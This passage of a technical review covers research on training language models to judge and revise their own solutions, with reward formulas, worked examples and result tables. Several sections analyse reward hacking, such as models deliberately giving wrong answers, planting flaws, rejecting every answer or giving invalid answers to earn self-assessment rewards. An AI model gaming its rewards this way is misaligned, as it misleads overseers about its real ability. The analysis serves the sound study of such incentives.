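| Self-verification with a buffer, Zhang and colleagues | Reasoning, then "Yes" or "No" | Program | Written verdicts on recent solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.7 and +3.7 points | Accuracy from 73.2% to 87.2% on MATH500 |

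Some of these gains may have other causes. RISE trains on an eighth more responses per step than its baseline, which gets no extra problems to compensate. About four-fifths of the 7B model's solving gain, and nearly all of the 3B model's, comes from AMC, the same small benchmark that accounted for the increase in checking words. Sareen and colleagues control better for the extra training, because they gave RL^V and its baselines the same training time.

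Zhang and colleagues compare the trained model's verdicts with those of the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any reinforcement learning. The rise from 73.2% to 87.2% therefore includes any gain that would have come from training the model only to solve problems. That gain could be large, since such training raised verdict accuracy from 16.2% to 32.9% in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

Yang and colleagues' comparison of LaSeR with GRPO changes both the training and the form of the verdict, because they asked the GRPO model for a written verdict but read LaSeR's from a token probability. A probe trained on the GRPO model's activations would have shown how much of the gap between the two models came from information the GRPO model already had. They also didn't run RISE or RL^V, so their results don't show whether a verdict read from a token probability is as good as a written one from the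 same model.

The remaining objection to written verdicts is the training time they add. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out that training takes substantially longer when solving and verifying are treated as two tasks, so they have the model produce its solution and its verdict in a single response.

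## How can an answer and its self-assessment be rewarded together?

Putting a solution and its verdict in one response saves a second prompt, but it changes what each reward affects. RISE uses separate prompts, so the reward for an accurate verdict trains only the text of the verdict. In a single response where every token gets the same advantage, as in standard GRPO, that reward also makes the solution more likely. This can encourage the model to write obviously wrong solutions, because they are the easiest to judge accurately.

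### When a deliberate mistake pays

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of a and an accurate verdict earns b. The model solves the problem with probability p and its verdict is right with probability q, so an honest attempt earns ap + bq on average. If the model instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and labels it wrong, it earns b every time. The deliberate mistake therefore pays when

b(1 − q) > a × p

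Suppose a and b are both 1, and 80% of the verdicts on honest attempts are right. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, an honest attempt earns 1.4 on average, while a deliberate mistake earns 1. If it solves the problem only 10% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.9 on average, which is less than a deliberate mistake earns.

These numbers are hypothetical and assume that the model judges its honest attempts in a fixed way. On the harder problem, it could instead call every honest attempt wrong, which would be accurate 90% of the time and bring the total to 1, the same as the deliberate mistake. In general, this policy earns ap + b(1 − p), which is more than b whenever a is greater than b. Making a correct answer worth more than an accurate verdict therefore removes the incentive for deliberate mistakes, if the model learns to reject its attempts at hard problems.

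Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied the extreme case in which the answer itself is not rewarded. They continued training a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had already learned to answer questions through reinforcement learning, but now rewarded only the accuracy of its stated confidence. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its answer accuracy fell to zero. When the researchers applied the same reward only to the text after the answer, answer accuracy stayed at 62%.

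### Rewarding accurate confidence

Their main method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), keeps a single reward for the whole response but uses a formula under which a deliberate mistake can't pay. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. A program then computes

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

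p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The final term is zero when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p². A deliberate mistake with a confidence of 0 earns 0, which is never more than p². Suppose the model gives 1,692 a 70% chance of being the product of 47 and 36, and 1,592 a 20% chance. If it states these chances as its confidence, the two answers earn 0.49 and 0.04 on average, so it does best to answer 1,692 and state 70%.

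The expected reward, p², rises slowly when the chance of success, p, is small, which could weaken the incentive to make progress on very hard problems. Raising p from 1% to 2% adds 0.0003 to the expected reward, compared with 0.01 when only correctness is rewarded.

Some formulas that reward honest confidence lack this protection. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, replaces the squared error with a penalty of −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. For a given answer, the model still does best by reporting its true confidence. But an answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is sure to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0. A deliberate mistake therefore earns a higher average reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

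Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and was asked to predict the next draw, but it could also give the invalid answer −1. Under the logarithmic score, Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 nearly every time. Under the squared error, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the logarithmic score didn't cause this collapse and accuracy was 59.5%, so a model with an incentive to answer wrongly doesn't always learn to do so.

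The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA or on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with a model rewarded only for correctness, both alone and with a second 7B model trained to predict when the first model's answers are right. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
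|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | With second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | With second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Six other tasks, after HotpotQA training | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
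| Six other tasks, after HotpotQA training | With second model | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Six other tasks, after HotpotQA training | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and cut calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, but most of the improvement in calibration could come from learning how often the model is right overall. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain has a calibration error of 0.37, so the comparison model was doing roughly that. A model that always stated 62% confidence would have a calibration error near zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its mean squared error would be about 0.235, against 0.21 for RLCR and 0.37 for the comparison model. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 shows that its confidence also carries some information about individual answers.

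In mathematics, the second model ranked answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78. RLCR matched that score when the researchers first fine-tuned the solver on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1.

The reward seems to matter more for calibration than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR was less effective on the newer Qwen3-8B, where the error fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

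### Scoring its own proof

RLCR relies on reference answers, which proofs usually lack. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the solver writes a proof and then an evaluation that ends with a score. A complete and rigorous proof should get 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. Before it was trained for this task, the solver tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

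The team first trained that verifier on proofs scored by mathematicians. It then supplies the labels for training the solver. If the response has the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the solver gives itself, and m is the quality of the solver's written evaluation, also from 0 to 1.

The last factor comes from a second check, which the team calls meta-verification. Without it, as in RISE, a verifier could earn full reward for the right score even if it described flaws that didn't exist. Mathematicians therefore graded a set of evaluations on whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and the team trained a model to do the same. Adding this check to the verifier's training raised the average quality of its evaluations from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately it scored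 proofs. The checking model also produced those quality figures, so they may overstate the improvement.

The formula gives these rewards to the solver:

| Proof deserves | Solver's own score | Evaluation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Sound | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | Invents flaws | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Sound | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | Names real flaws | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | Invents flaws | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Misses the flaws | 0 |

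Admitting failure earns some reward, but much less than a correct proof. With weights of 0.76 on the proof and 0.24 on the self-assessment, and self-assessments that are right 80% of the time, making a deliberate error earns more reward than an honest attempt only when the solver has less than about a 6% chance of success. A proof with minor errors earns 0.38 even if its self-assessment earns nothing, so partial progress also beats a deliberate failure, which earns at most 0.24.

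The second check stops the solver from gaining reward by calling every attempt at a hard problem wrong, because the solver must also name a real flaw. But it can also encourage the solver to plant flaws, since a planted flaw is easier to name than an accidental one. If an honest attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, and the solver always scores it 0 but finds the real flaw in only half of the wrong attempts, its average reward is about 0.15. With a planted flaw, the reward is 0.24. Shao and colleagues don't report solvers planting flaws, and they don't compare other weights, so their results don't establish how much the choice of 0.76 and 0.24 matters.

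In the refinement experiment, the solver receives its previous proof and evaluation and tries to fix the flaws it found. It stops when it gives itself a full score or has made eight attempts. The researchers ran this process 32 times on each of 31 problems that countries had proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The average score of the final proofs rose substantially when the solver could make more attempts. For each problem, the proof the solver scored highest was also much better than the average of the 32.

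However, the team's own verifier graded these proofs, and the solver had been trained to score well on earlier versions of it. If the solver and verifier both miss the same kind of gap in a proof, refinement can raise the score without closing the gap.

In a larger search, the final solver both wrote and evaluated proofs. It began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 evaluations of each, then repeatedly rewrote the best proofs in response to the evaluations. The search ended after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 evaluations. According to the mathematicians who graded the results, the solver solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

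Shao and colleagues also report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks and that the solver usually identified the real flaws in its other proofs. This is encouraging evidence that the model avoids accepting flawed proofs, but only four problems across the three contests were not fully solved. The results also don't isolate the value of self-assessment, because the search used so much sampling.

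### Why models repeat their first answer

Other researchers have trained the revision itself. Their main difficulty has been that models learn to give the same answer twice. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. It answered a MATH problem, read an instruction saying that there might be an error, and answered again. They first tried fine-tuning it on different sets of paired answers:

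| Fine-tuning data | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Training only on successful corrections taught the model to change its answers, but not when to change them. Adding pairs in which both the first and second answers were right stopped the model from spoiling right answers, but the model also stopped fixing wrong ones. It also got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers written by its original version, but worse at correcting its own new ones.

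Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts has a similar problem. The model can get more reward by improving its first answer and then copying it, since copying never makes a right answer wrong. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, discourages copying in two stages. The first stage trains the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would write, so the reward can rise only through better revisions. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

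The original model's accuracy on MATH fell by 11.2 percentage points between its first and second answers. SCoRe improved this change by 15.6 points, so most of the improvement came from eliminating the loss, and the second answers were only about 4.4 points more accurate than the first.

### Revising only after a rejection

SCoRe has the model revise every answer without first judging whether it is correct. In *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the model judges its first answer and tries again only if it judges that answer wrong. During training, each right answer and each accurate judgment receives a reward of 1. A revision also receives a bonus if it fixes a wrong answer and a penalty if it makes a right answer wrong.

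If these rewards all counted towards the first answer, they would create a new incentive for deliberate mistakes. A right answer followed by an approval would earn 2, while a deliberately wrong answer followed by an accurate rejection and a right revision would earn 2 plus the bonus. PAG prevents this by training each turn only on its own reward, so a wrong first answer gets no reward from later turns.

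The verdicts needed the same separation. When Jiang and colleagues let later rewards count towards earlier turns, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because a rejection gave it another chance to earn a reward. Suppose the model thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right, and revision would keep 90% of right answers right and fix 20% of wrong ones. Approving the answer earns 0.8 on average. Leaving aside the bonus, rejecting it earns 0.2 for the verdict and 0.76 for the revised answer, or 0.96 in total. When only the verdict's own reward counts, rejecting earns just 0.2, so approving is better.

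In another ablation (a test that changes or removes one part of a method), the model had to revise every answer, regardless of its verdict. It soon changed its answers much less often, as it did with ordinary two-answer training. Allowing a revision only after the model rejects an answer avoids this because the model no longer has to revise answers it has judged correct.

The table gives accuracy before and after the second turn. Jiang and colleagues wrote their own version of SCoRe because the original code wasn't public.

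| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500 | Llama3-8B on MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 61.6% → 62.4% | 32.4% → 32.4% | 34.7% → 35.5% |
| Two answers, no verdict | 62.1% → 64.0% | 33.3% → 35.4% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| SCoRe | 61.9% → 63.9% | 32.0% → 35.2% | 34.8% → 37.4% |
| PAG | 62.2% → 65.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% | 36.3% → 38.3% |

PAG had the highest final accuracy in all three cases. In two of them, SCoRe improved more from the first answer to the second, but PAG still led because its first answers were better.

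Its verdicts were much better than its revisions. On MATH500, the 1.5B model accepted 91% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones, while the 7B model accepted 94% and 24%. The verifier gains were about 19 and 14 points. Before training, the 1.5B model accepted 53% of its right answers and rejected 4% of its wrong ones. Many of its verdicts at that stage were probably unreadable, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format.

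These figures also show that the trained 1.5B model fails to fix most of the wrong answers it rejects. Out of 100 answers, it correctly rejects about 25 wrong ones and mistakenly rejects about 5 right ones, but revision adds only 3 right answers overall. Even if revision made all 5 of those right answers wrong, it would have fixed only about 8 of the 25 wrong ones. Better verdicts would therefore add little unless the model also got better at finding new answers. Jiang and colleagues found that further turns helped, but much less than the first revision.

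### Learning to revise from examples

*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the same loop inside one response. After each solution, the model must write a verdict, then solve the problem again if the verdict is "incorrect" or stop if it is "correct". Because models rarely do this unprompted, the researchers first fine-tuned each one on 3,000 to 5,000 constructed examples. Each example has up to four solutions. All but the last are the model's own wrong solutions, each followed by a verdict of "incorrect".

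Imitating such an example in full would teach the model to make a mistake before giving the right answer. Ma and colleagues therefore train it only on the verdicts and the final solution. The earlier solutions stay in the context, so the model learns to respond to them without learning to write them.

The researchers also chose what kind of check the training examples would show. The models they asked to write verdicts tended to solve the problem again and compare answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on such verdicts produced a verifier that accepted 91% of right first answers and 43% of wrong ones. Training on verdicts that examined the answer without solving the problem again lowered these rates to 83% and 32%. The researchers used the second kind because it caught more mistakes, even though it also rejected more right answers.

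Reinforcement learning followed, with two alternative rewards. The outcome reward gives the whole response +1 if the last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong. An accurate verdict adds no reward by itself, so the model gains nothing by making a mistake on purpose and then recognising it. Repeating a wrong answer doesn't help either, because the last solution is still wrong.

The process version rewards every solution and verdict separately with +1 or −1. It compares each one with others that follow the same record of successes and failures. For example, if the model's first solution was wrong and the model correctly rejected it, the process version compares the second solution only with others that followed a wrong solution and a correct rejection. A model that repeats its rejected answer then does worse than one that finds the right answer.

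| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After process rewards | After outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 36.7% | 38.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.3% | 42.4% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 62.4% |

These are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both rewards also made verdicts more accurate, increased the share of wrong answers that the model fixed and reduced the share of right answers that it changed to wrong ones. Qian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SVSR*, adapt the approach to questions about images. A stronger model ranks whole responses, partly on the quality of their checks.

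Most of the large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B came before reinforcement learning, and learning to check answers may have contributed little to it. Fine-tuning the same model on an equal number of long solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview raised its average to 58.4%, almost as much as the *S²R* examples did. Ma and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning on the same problems without the verdicts, so the further rise to 62.4% includes any gain from more practice at solving.

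## Does learning to verify make a better solver?

Most of the methods so far reward solving and judging together, so any improvement in the solver could come from practice at solving. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues separated the two by training models on verdicts alone. These models solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve. The reason is less clear, as is how much either group improved on the original models.

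### Training on verdicts alone

Chen and colleagues trained two copies of each of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained both copies with GRPO for 1,000 steps on the same mathematics problems, using 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. They rewarded one copy only for correct solutions and the other only for judging its own answers accurately.

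The model judges its own latest answers, half of which are correct. The researchers discard malformed and overlong responses, as well as any problem on which every answer was wrong. They choose the 128 answers from a wide range of problems. The verification prompt contains the problem and the answer, but apparently not the working.

The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-Instruct size | Accuracy: trained to judge | Accuracy: trained to solve | Tokens per response: trained to judge | Tokens per response: trained to solve |
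|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 21.7% | 20.2% | 1,227 | 1,604 |
| 3B | 29.5% | 28.5% | 1,936 | 3,273 |
| 7B | 38.4% | 38.9% | 1,152 | 4,458 |

The differences in accuracy are small, and the paper doesn't report how much accuracy varies across repeated training runs, so a second run might reverse them. The difference in output length is much larger. The 7B model trained to judge wrote about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve.

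At 1.5B, the model trained to judge did better on all six benchmarks. At the larger sizes, the results were mixed:

| Benchmark | 3B: judge | 3B: solve | 7B: judge | 7B: solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 46.7% | 50.9% | 59.7% | 65.3% |
| Minerva Math | 17.1% | 17.0% | 25.2% | 25.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.1% | 27.4% | 39.8% | 37.8% |
| MATH500 | 65.6% | 59.6% | 74.7% | 70.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.2% | 8.1% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
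| AIME 2025 | 6.3% | 8.1% | 11.7% | 18.1% |

Both larger models trained to judge scored lower on AMC and AIME 2025. Of the six benchmarks, only AIME 2025 has problems newer than the models, so it best tests whether the benefit extends to problems they can't have seen in pretraining. But it has only 30 problems, and the 7B model's deficit is about two problems.

### Combining the two tasks

Chen and colleagues also tried two ways of combining the tasks. In one, the model trained on judging answers for 400 steps and then on solving problems for 600. In the other, it alternated between the two, judging answers from the solving steps it had just completed. They compared these with a mixed method, based on Zhang and colleagues' work, that trains the model on both tasks in every step.

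| Size | Solving only | Verdicts only | Mixed in every step | Verdicts, then solving | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 21.1% | 21.6% | 22.7% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 28.5% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 37.2% | 38.7% | 40.3% |

Alternating between training on solving and training on verdicts beat solving-only training at every model size, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. At 7B it also avoided most of the losses from training on verdicts alone, scoring 68.0% on AMC and 17.7% on AIME 2025. Training on verdicts first was less useful, as the 600 steps of solving that followed left each model within half a point of the one trained only on verdicts.

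Mixing solving and verification in every training step lowered the 7B model's average by 1.7 points. Sareen and colleagues saw a similar conflict in RL^V, where putting more weight on verdicts eventually hurt solving. Alternating between the two tasks may reduce this conflict, though Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the tasks push the model's parameters in different directions.

### Does learning to solve make a better verifier?

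Chen and colleagues describe the relationship as one-sided, with verification training improving solving but solving training not improving verification. Their own figures only partly support the second claim. They asked each model to judge solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Size | Original model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
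| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Solving-only training didn't improve the 1.5B model's verdicts and made the 3B model's worse. But it raised the 7B model's verdict accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training on verdicts. The models were judging another model's work, so these results don't directly measure self-verification. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) tested self-verification with Qwen3-8B and found that training the solver improved it slightly.

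The one-sided pattern is therefore clearest in the smallest model. A larger model may already be able to compare a solution with its own working, in which case getting better at mathematics would be enough to improve its verdicts.

### Did either kind of training help much?

The main comparison doesn't include the original models' solving accuracy. Two methods can produce equally good solvers because both work, or because neither changes much. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores for the original models on MATH, which can be set beside Chen and colleagues' results on MATH500, a sample of the same problems:

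| Size | Original model on MATH, as Qwen reported | Trained to solve, on MATH500 | Trained to judge, on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.2% | 53.7% | 54.6% |
| 3B | 65.9% | 59.6% | 65.6% |
| 7B | 75.5% | 70.9% | 74.7% |

On these figures, training on verdicts left the models about where they began, and training on solutions made them worse. The test sets and prompts differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, the 1.5B model improved with either kind of training. With majority voting, the original model scored 52.2% on MATH500, the one trained to solve 54.2% and the one trained to judge 55.2%. The paper has no such comparison for the larger models.

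Missing or low baselines are a wider problem in this field. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most gave the original models lower scores than Qwen's own releases or standardized tests did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested.

If the original models already wrote short solutions, the difference in length also needs another explanation. Training on verdicts may have left solution length unchanged, while training on solutions made responses longer, as it did for R1-Zero.

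### Why judging answers might improve solving

Chen and colleagues think that practice at judging solutions helps the model detect mistakes in its own reasoning. To test this, they took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reasoning on 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to include errors. Each model then continued from the faulty openings. The model trained to judge reached the right answer significantly more often than the original model or the one trained to solve.

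This is the best evidence for their explanation, because solving-only training produced only a marginal gain on the same test. But the test counts right answers rather than errors found, so a model could also do well by ignoring the faulty opening and solving the problem again.

Solving the problem again may in fact be much of what verification training teaches. Suppose the prompt contains only "47 × 36" and an answer, and the model always multiplies again and compares:

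- If the answer shown is 1,692, its verdict is right exactly when its new calculation is right. The reward is the same as in ordinary solving training.
- If the answer shown is 1,592, its verdict is right whenever the new calculation gives anything else. A new calculation that gives 1,602 earns the reward even though it is wrong.

Let m be the share of wrong calculations that repeat the wrong answer shown. Half the answers in each batch are right, so a correct calculation always earns the reward and a wrong one earns it with probability ½(1 − m). The average advantage of calculating correctly, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is therefore

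1 − ½(1 − m) = ½(1 + m)

times what it would be in solving training. Even if the model never repeats the wrong answer, this is half the usual signal.

Half the usual reward signal could be enough to train a solver. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. This cuts the average signal to a fifth, yet Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. So a model trained only on verdicts might become a better solver through ordinary practice, without getting better at spotting errors.

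The labels also give information about the answers. Labeling 1,692 "correct" reveals the answer, while labeling 1,592 "incorrect" rules out only that number.

Results from methods with very short verdicts fit this account. LaSeR reads its verdict from one token, which leaves no room for a new calculation. Without its later mixing of scores, it slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's solving accuracy. *CoVerRL* (2026) removed the reasoning from Qwen3-1.7B-Base's verification training, and the model's verdicts shrank from over 500 tokens to just "correct" or "wrong" within 100 steps. Verification accuracy suffered, which suggests that good verdicts depend on the reasoning before them. Comparing the solving accuracy of the two versions would show whether the reasoning is also what helps the solver.

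Problem selection might also matter. Verification training leaves out problems on which every attempt fails, but the description of solving-only training includes no such filter. In GRPO, the solver learns nothing from those problems, so some of the 128 prompts per step in solving-only training may have been wasted. Verification training also generates about twice as many responses per step, because the model has to solve problems before it can judge the answers.

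Shorter responses could raise accuracy directly. Chen and colleagues capped responses at 10,240 tokens, and the 7B model trained to solve averaged 7,053 on AIME 2024, so some of its responses were probably cut off. But length seems to help on other problems. On AIME 2025, the same model averaged 6,397 tokens and beat the model trained to judge, which averaged 1,369. In *VeriThinker* (2025), which Chen and colleagues cite, training a model to imitate fixed-format verdicts on other models' solutions shortened its responses but sometimes made it slightly worse at solving.

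### When random rewards work

Alternatively, the content of the verdicts may hardly matter. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and several kinds of reward. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 points |
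| Matching the original model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin toss give right and wrong solutions alike an average advantage of zero. The researchers attribute the gain to GRPO's cap on each update. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since the model wrote the response, the cap removes the training signal to raise it further but keeps the signal to lower it. A token that starts at 2% reaches this point at 2.4%, but one that starts at 85% never does, because it would have to reach 102%. Random rewards therefore tend to suppress rare choices and reinforce what the model already does most often.

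Qwen2.5-Math-7B happened to have a useful habit of writing Python code in its solutions. About 65% of them contained code, which the model couldn't run, and those solutions were right far more often than the others. Training with random rewards increased the share to over 90%. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. With the cap disabled, random rewards gave no meaningful improvement on average, though individual runs varied widely.

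Other researchers dispute the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the MATH-500 problems in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the model improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training data were not contaminated, and that random rewards work mainly by changing how varied the model's outputs are.

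Shao and colleagues found that random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports effects from random rewards in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, models trained on strings of random tokens with random rewards ended with very different accuracy depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a math problem. Verification prompts also contain mathematics, so training on them could strengthen useful habits whatever the rewards.

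There are reasons to doubt that this explains Chen and colleagues' results. They didn't use the mathematical versions of Qwen, and they raised the upper cap on updates, which should weaken the bias against rare choices. Shao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models Chen and colleagues used, and random rewards barely improved it over 100 steps.

However, correct rewards barely improved the 7B model either. The researchers suggest that its earlier reinforcement learning had already produced most of the available gain. Matching solving-only training is therefore a low bar, at least for this model.

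The direct control would repeat the verification training with the same prompts and number of steps, but choose at random which verdict earns the reward. If the solver improved as much as before, the accuracy of its verdicts couldn't be the cause. Chen and colleagues didn't run this control. They would also need a solving-only run on the same filtered problems to separate the effect of learning to spot errors from the effect of practice.

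### Learning from written critiques

Supervised fine-tuning provides separate evidence that learning to judge answers helps a model solve problems. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a model a question and a possibly flawed answer, and trains it to imitate GPT-4o's critique of that answer. Models trained this way scored 4% to 10% higher on six mathematics benchmarks than models trained to imitate solutions. The method worked on DeepSeek-Math as well as Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math.

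But a critique from GPT-4o can explain the correct method as well as judge the answer, so the smaller model may be learning mathematics from a stronger one. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) compared training on a model's own critiques with training on critiques by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024, one round of correction raised accuracy from 23.3% to 33.3% with the model's own critiques and to 40.0% with DeepSeek-R1's. The difference is only two problems out of 30, but it suggests that some of the benefit comes from the stronger model's knowledge.

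Chen and colleagues trained their models without a stronger teacher, which makes their result more interesting if it holds up. They note that they tested only small models, mainly on mathematics, and that planning and problems involving images remain open questions. Testing Llama would be particularly useful. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, while Qwen2.5-7B tolerated 40%. If verification training works by giving the solver a weaker version of its usual reward, it may therefore work less well for Llama.

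## What does self-verification add at test time?

A trained model's verdicts on its own solutions can raise its accuracy in two ways. The model can solve a problem several times and use the verdicts to choose among its solutions, which works only if at least one is right. It can also use a verify-and-revise loop, in which it judges one solution, revises it after a rejection and judges it again. This loop can reach answers that separate attempts would miss, but it ends with a wrong answer if the model accepts one. Both methods use compute that could instead go toward generating more solutions and taking a majority vote.

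### Weighted voting

The weighted vote used with RL^V picks the answer whose solutions have the highest total score:

chosen answer = argmax_a Σ r_i, summed over the solutions i whose answer is a

Here r_i is the score of solution i. If every score is 1, this is a majority vote. The main alternative, best-of-N, takes the answer of the single highest-scoring solution. Suppose a model tries 47 × 36 eight times:

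| Answer | Votes | Scores | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,592 | 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,692 | 3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 1,962 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Majority voting picks 1,592, best-of-N picks 1,962, and only the weighted vote picks 1,692. One wrong solution with too high a score is enough to make best-of-N fail, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on AIME 2025, sampling 32 solutions per problem from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and scoring them with a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N was right 60.8% of the time, majority voting 66.6% and weighted voting 68.8%.

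With yes-or-no verdicts, the right answer keeps a share t of its votes (the true acceptance rate) and a wrong answer keeps a share f (the false acceptance rate). Given enough solutions, the right answer wins if t/f is larger than the ratio of the wrong answer's votes to its own. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, the right answer can win even when it is outvoted two to one. If the verifier accepts 70% of wrong ones, the right answer can overcome only a ratio below about 1.3 to one. Here f is the rate for that particular wrong answer, which may be above average if the mistake is tempting.

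Models' own verdicts are good enough to improve voting, though not always. Liu and colleagues found that RISE models of every size did better when they weighted votes by their own scores. Chen and colleagues report consistent gains from combining votes with verdicts, and Sareen and colleagues found that weighted voting beat both alternatives once there were at least eight solutions. But in *FineVerify* (2026), which tests models on questions that require searching for information, weighting four attempts by the model's stated confidence raised one model's accuracy from 49.5% to 57.5% on one benchmark and lowered it from 78.1% to 76.6% on another.

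### Comparing solutions in pairs

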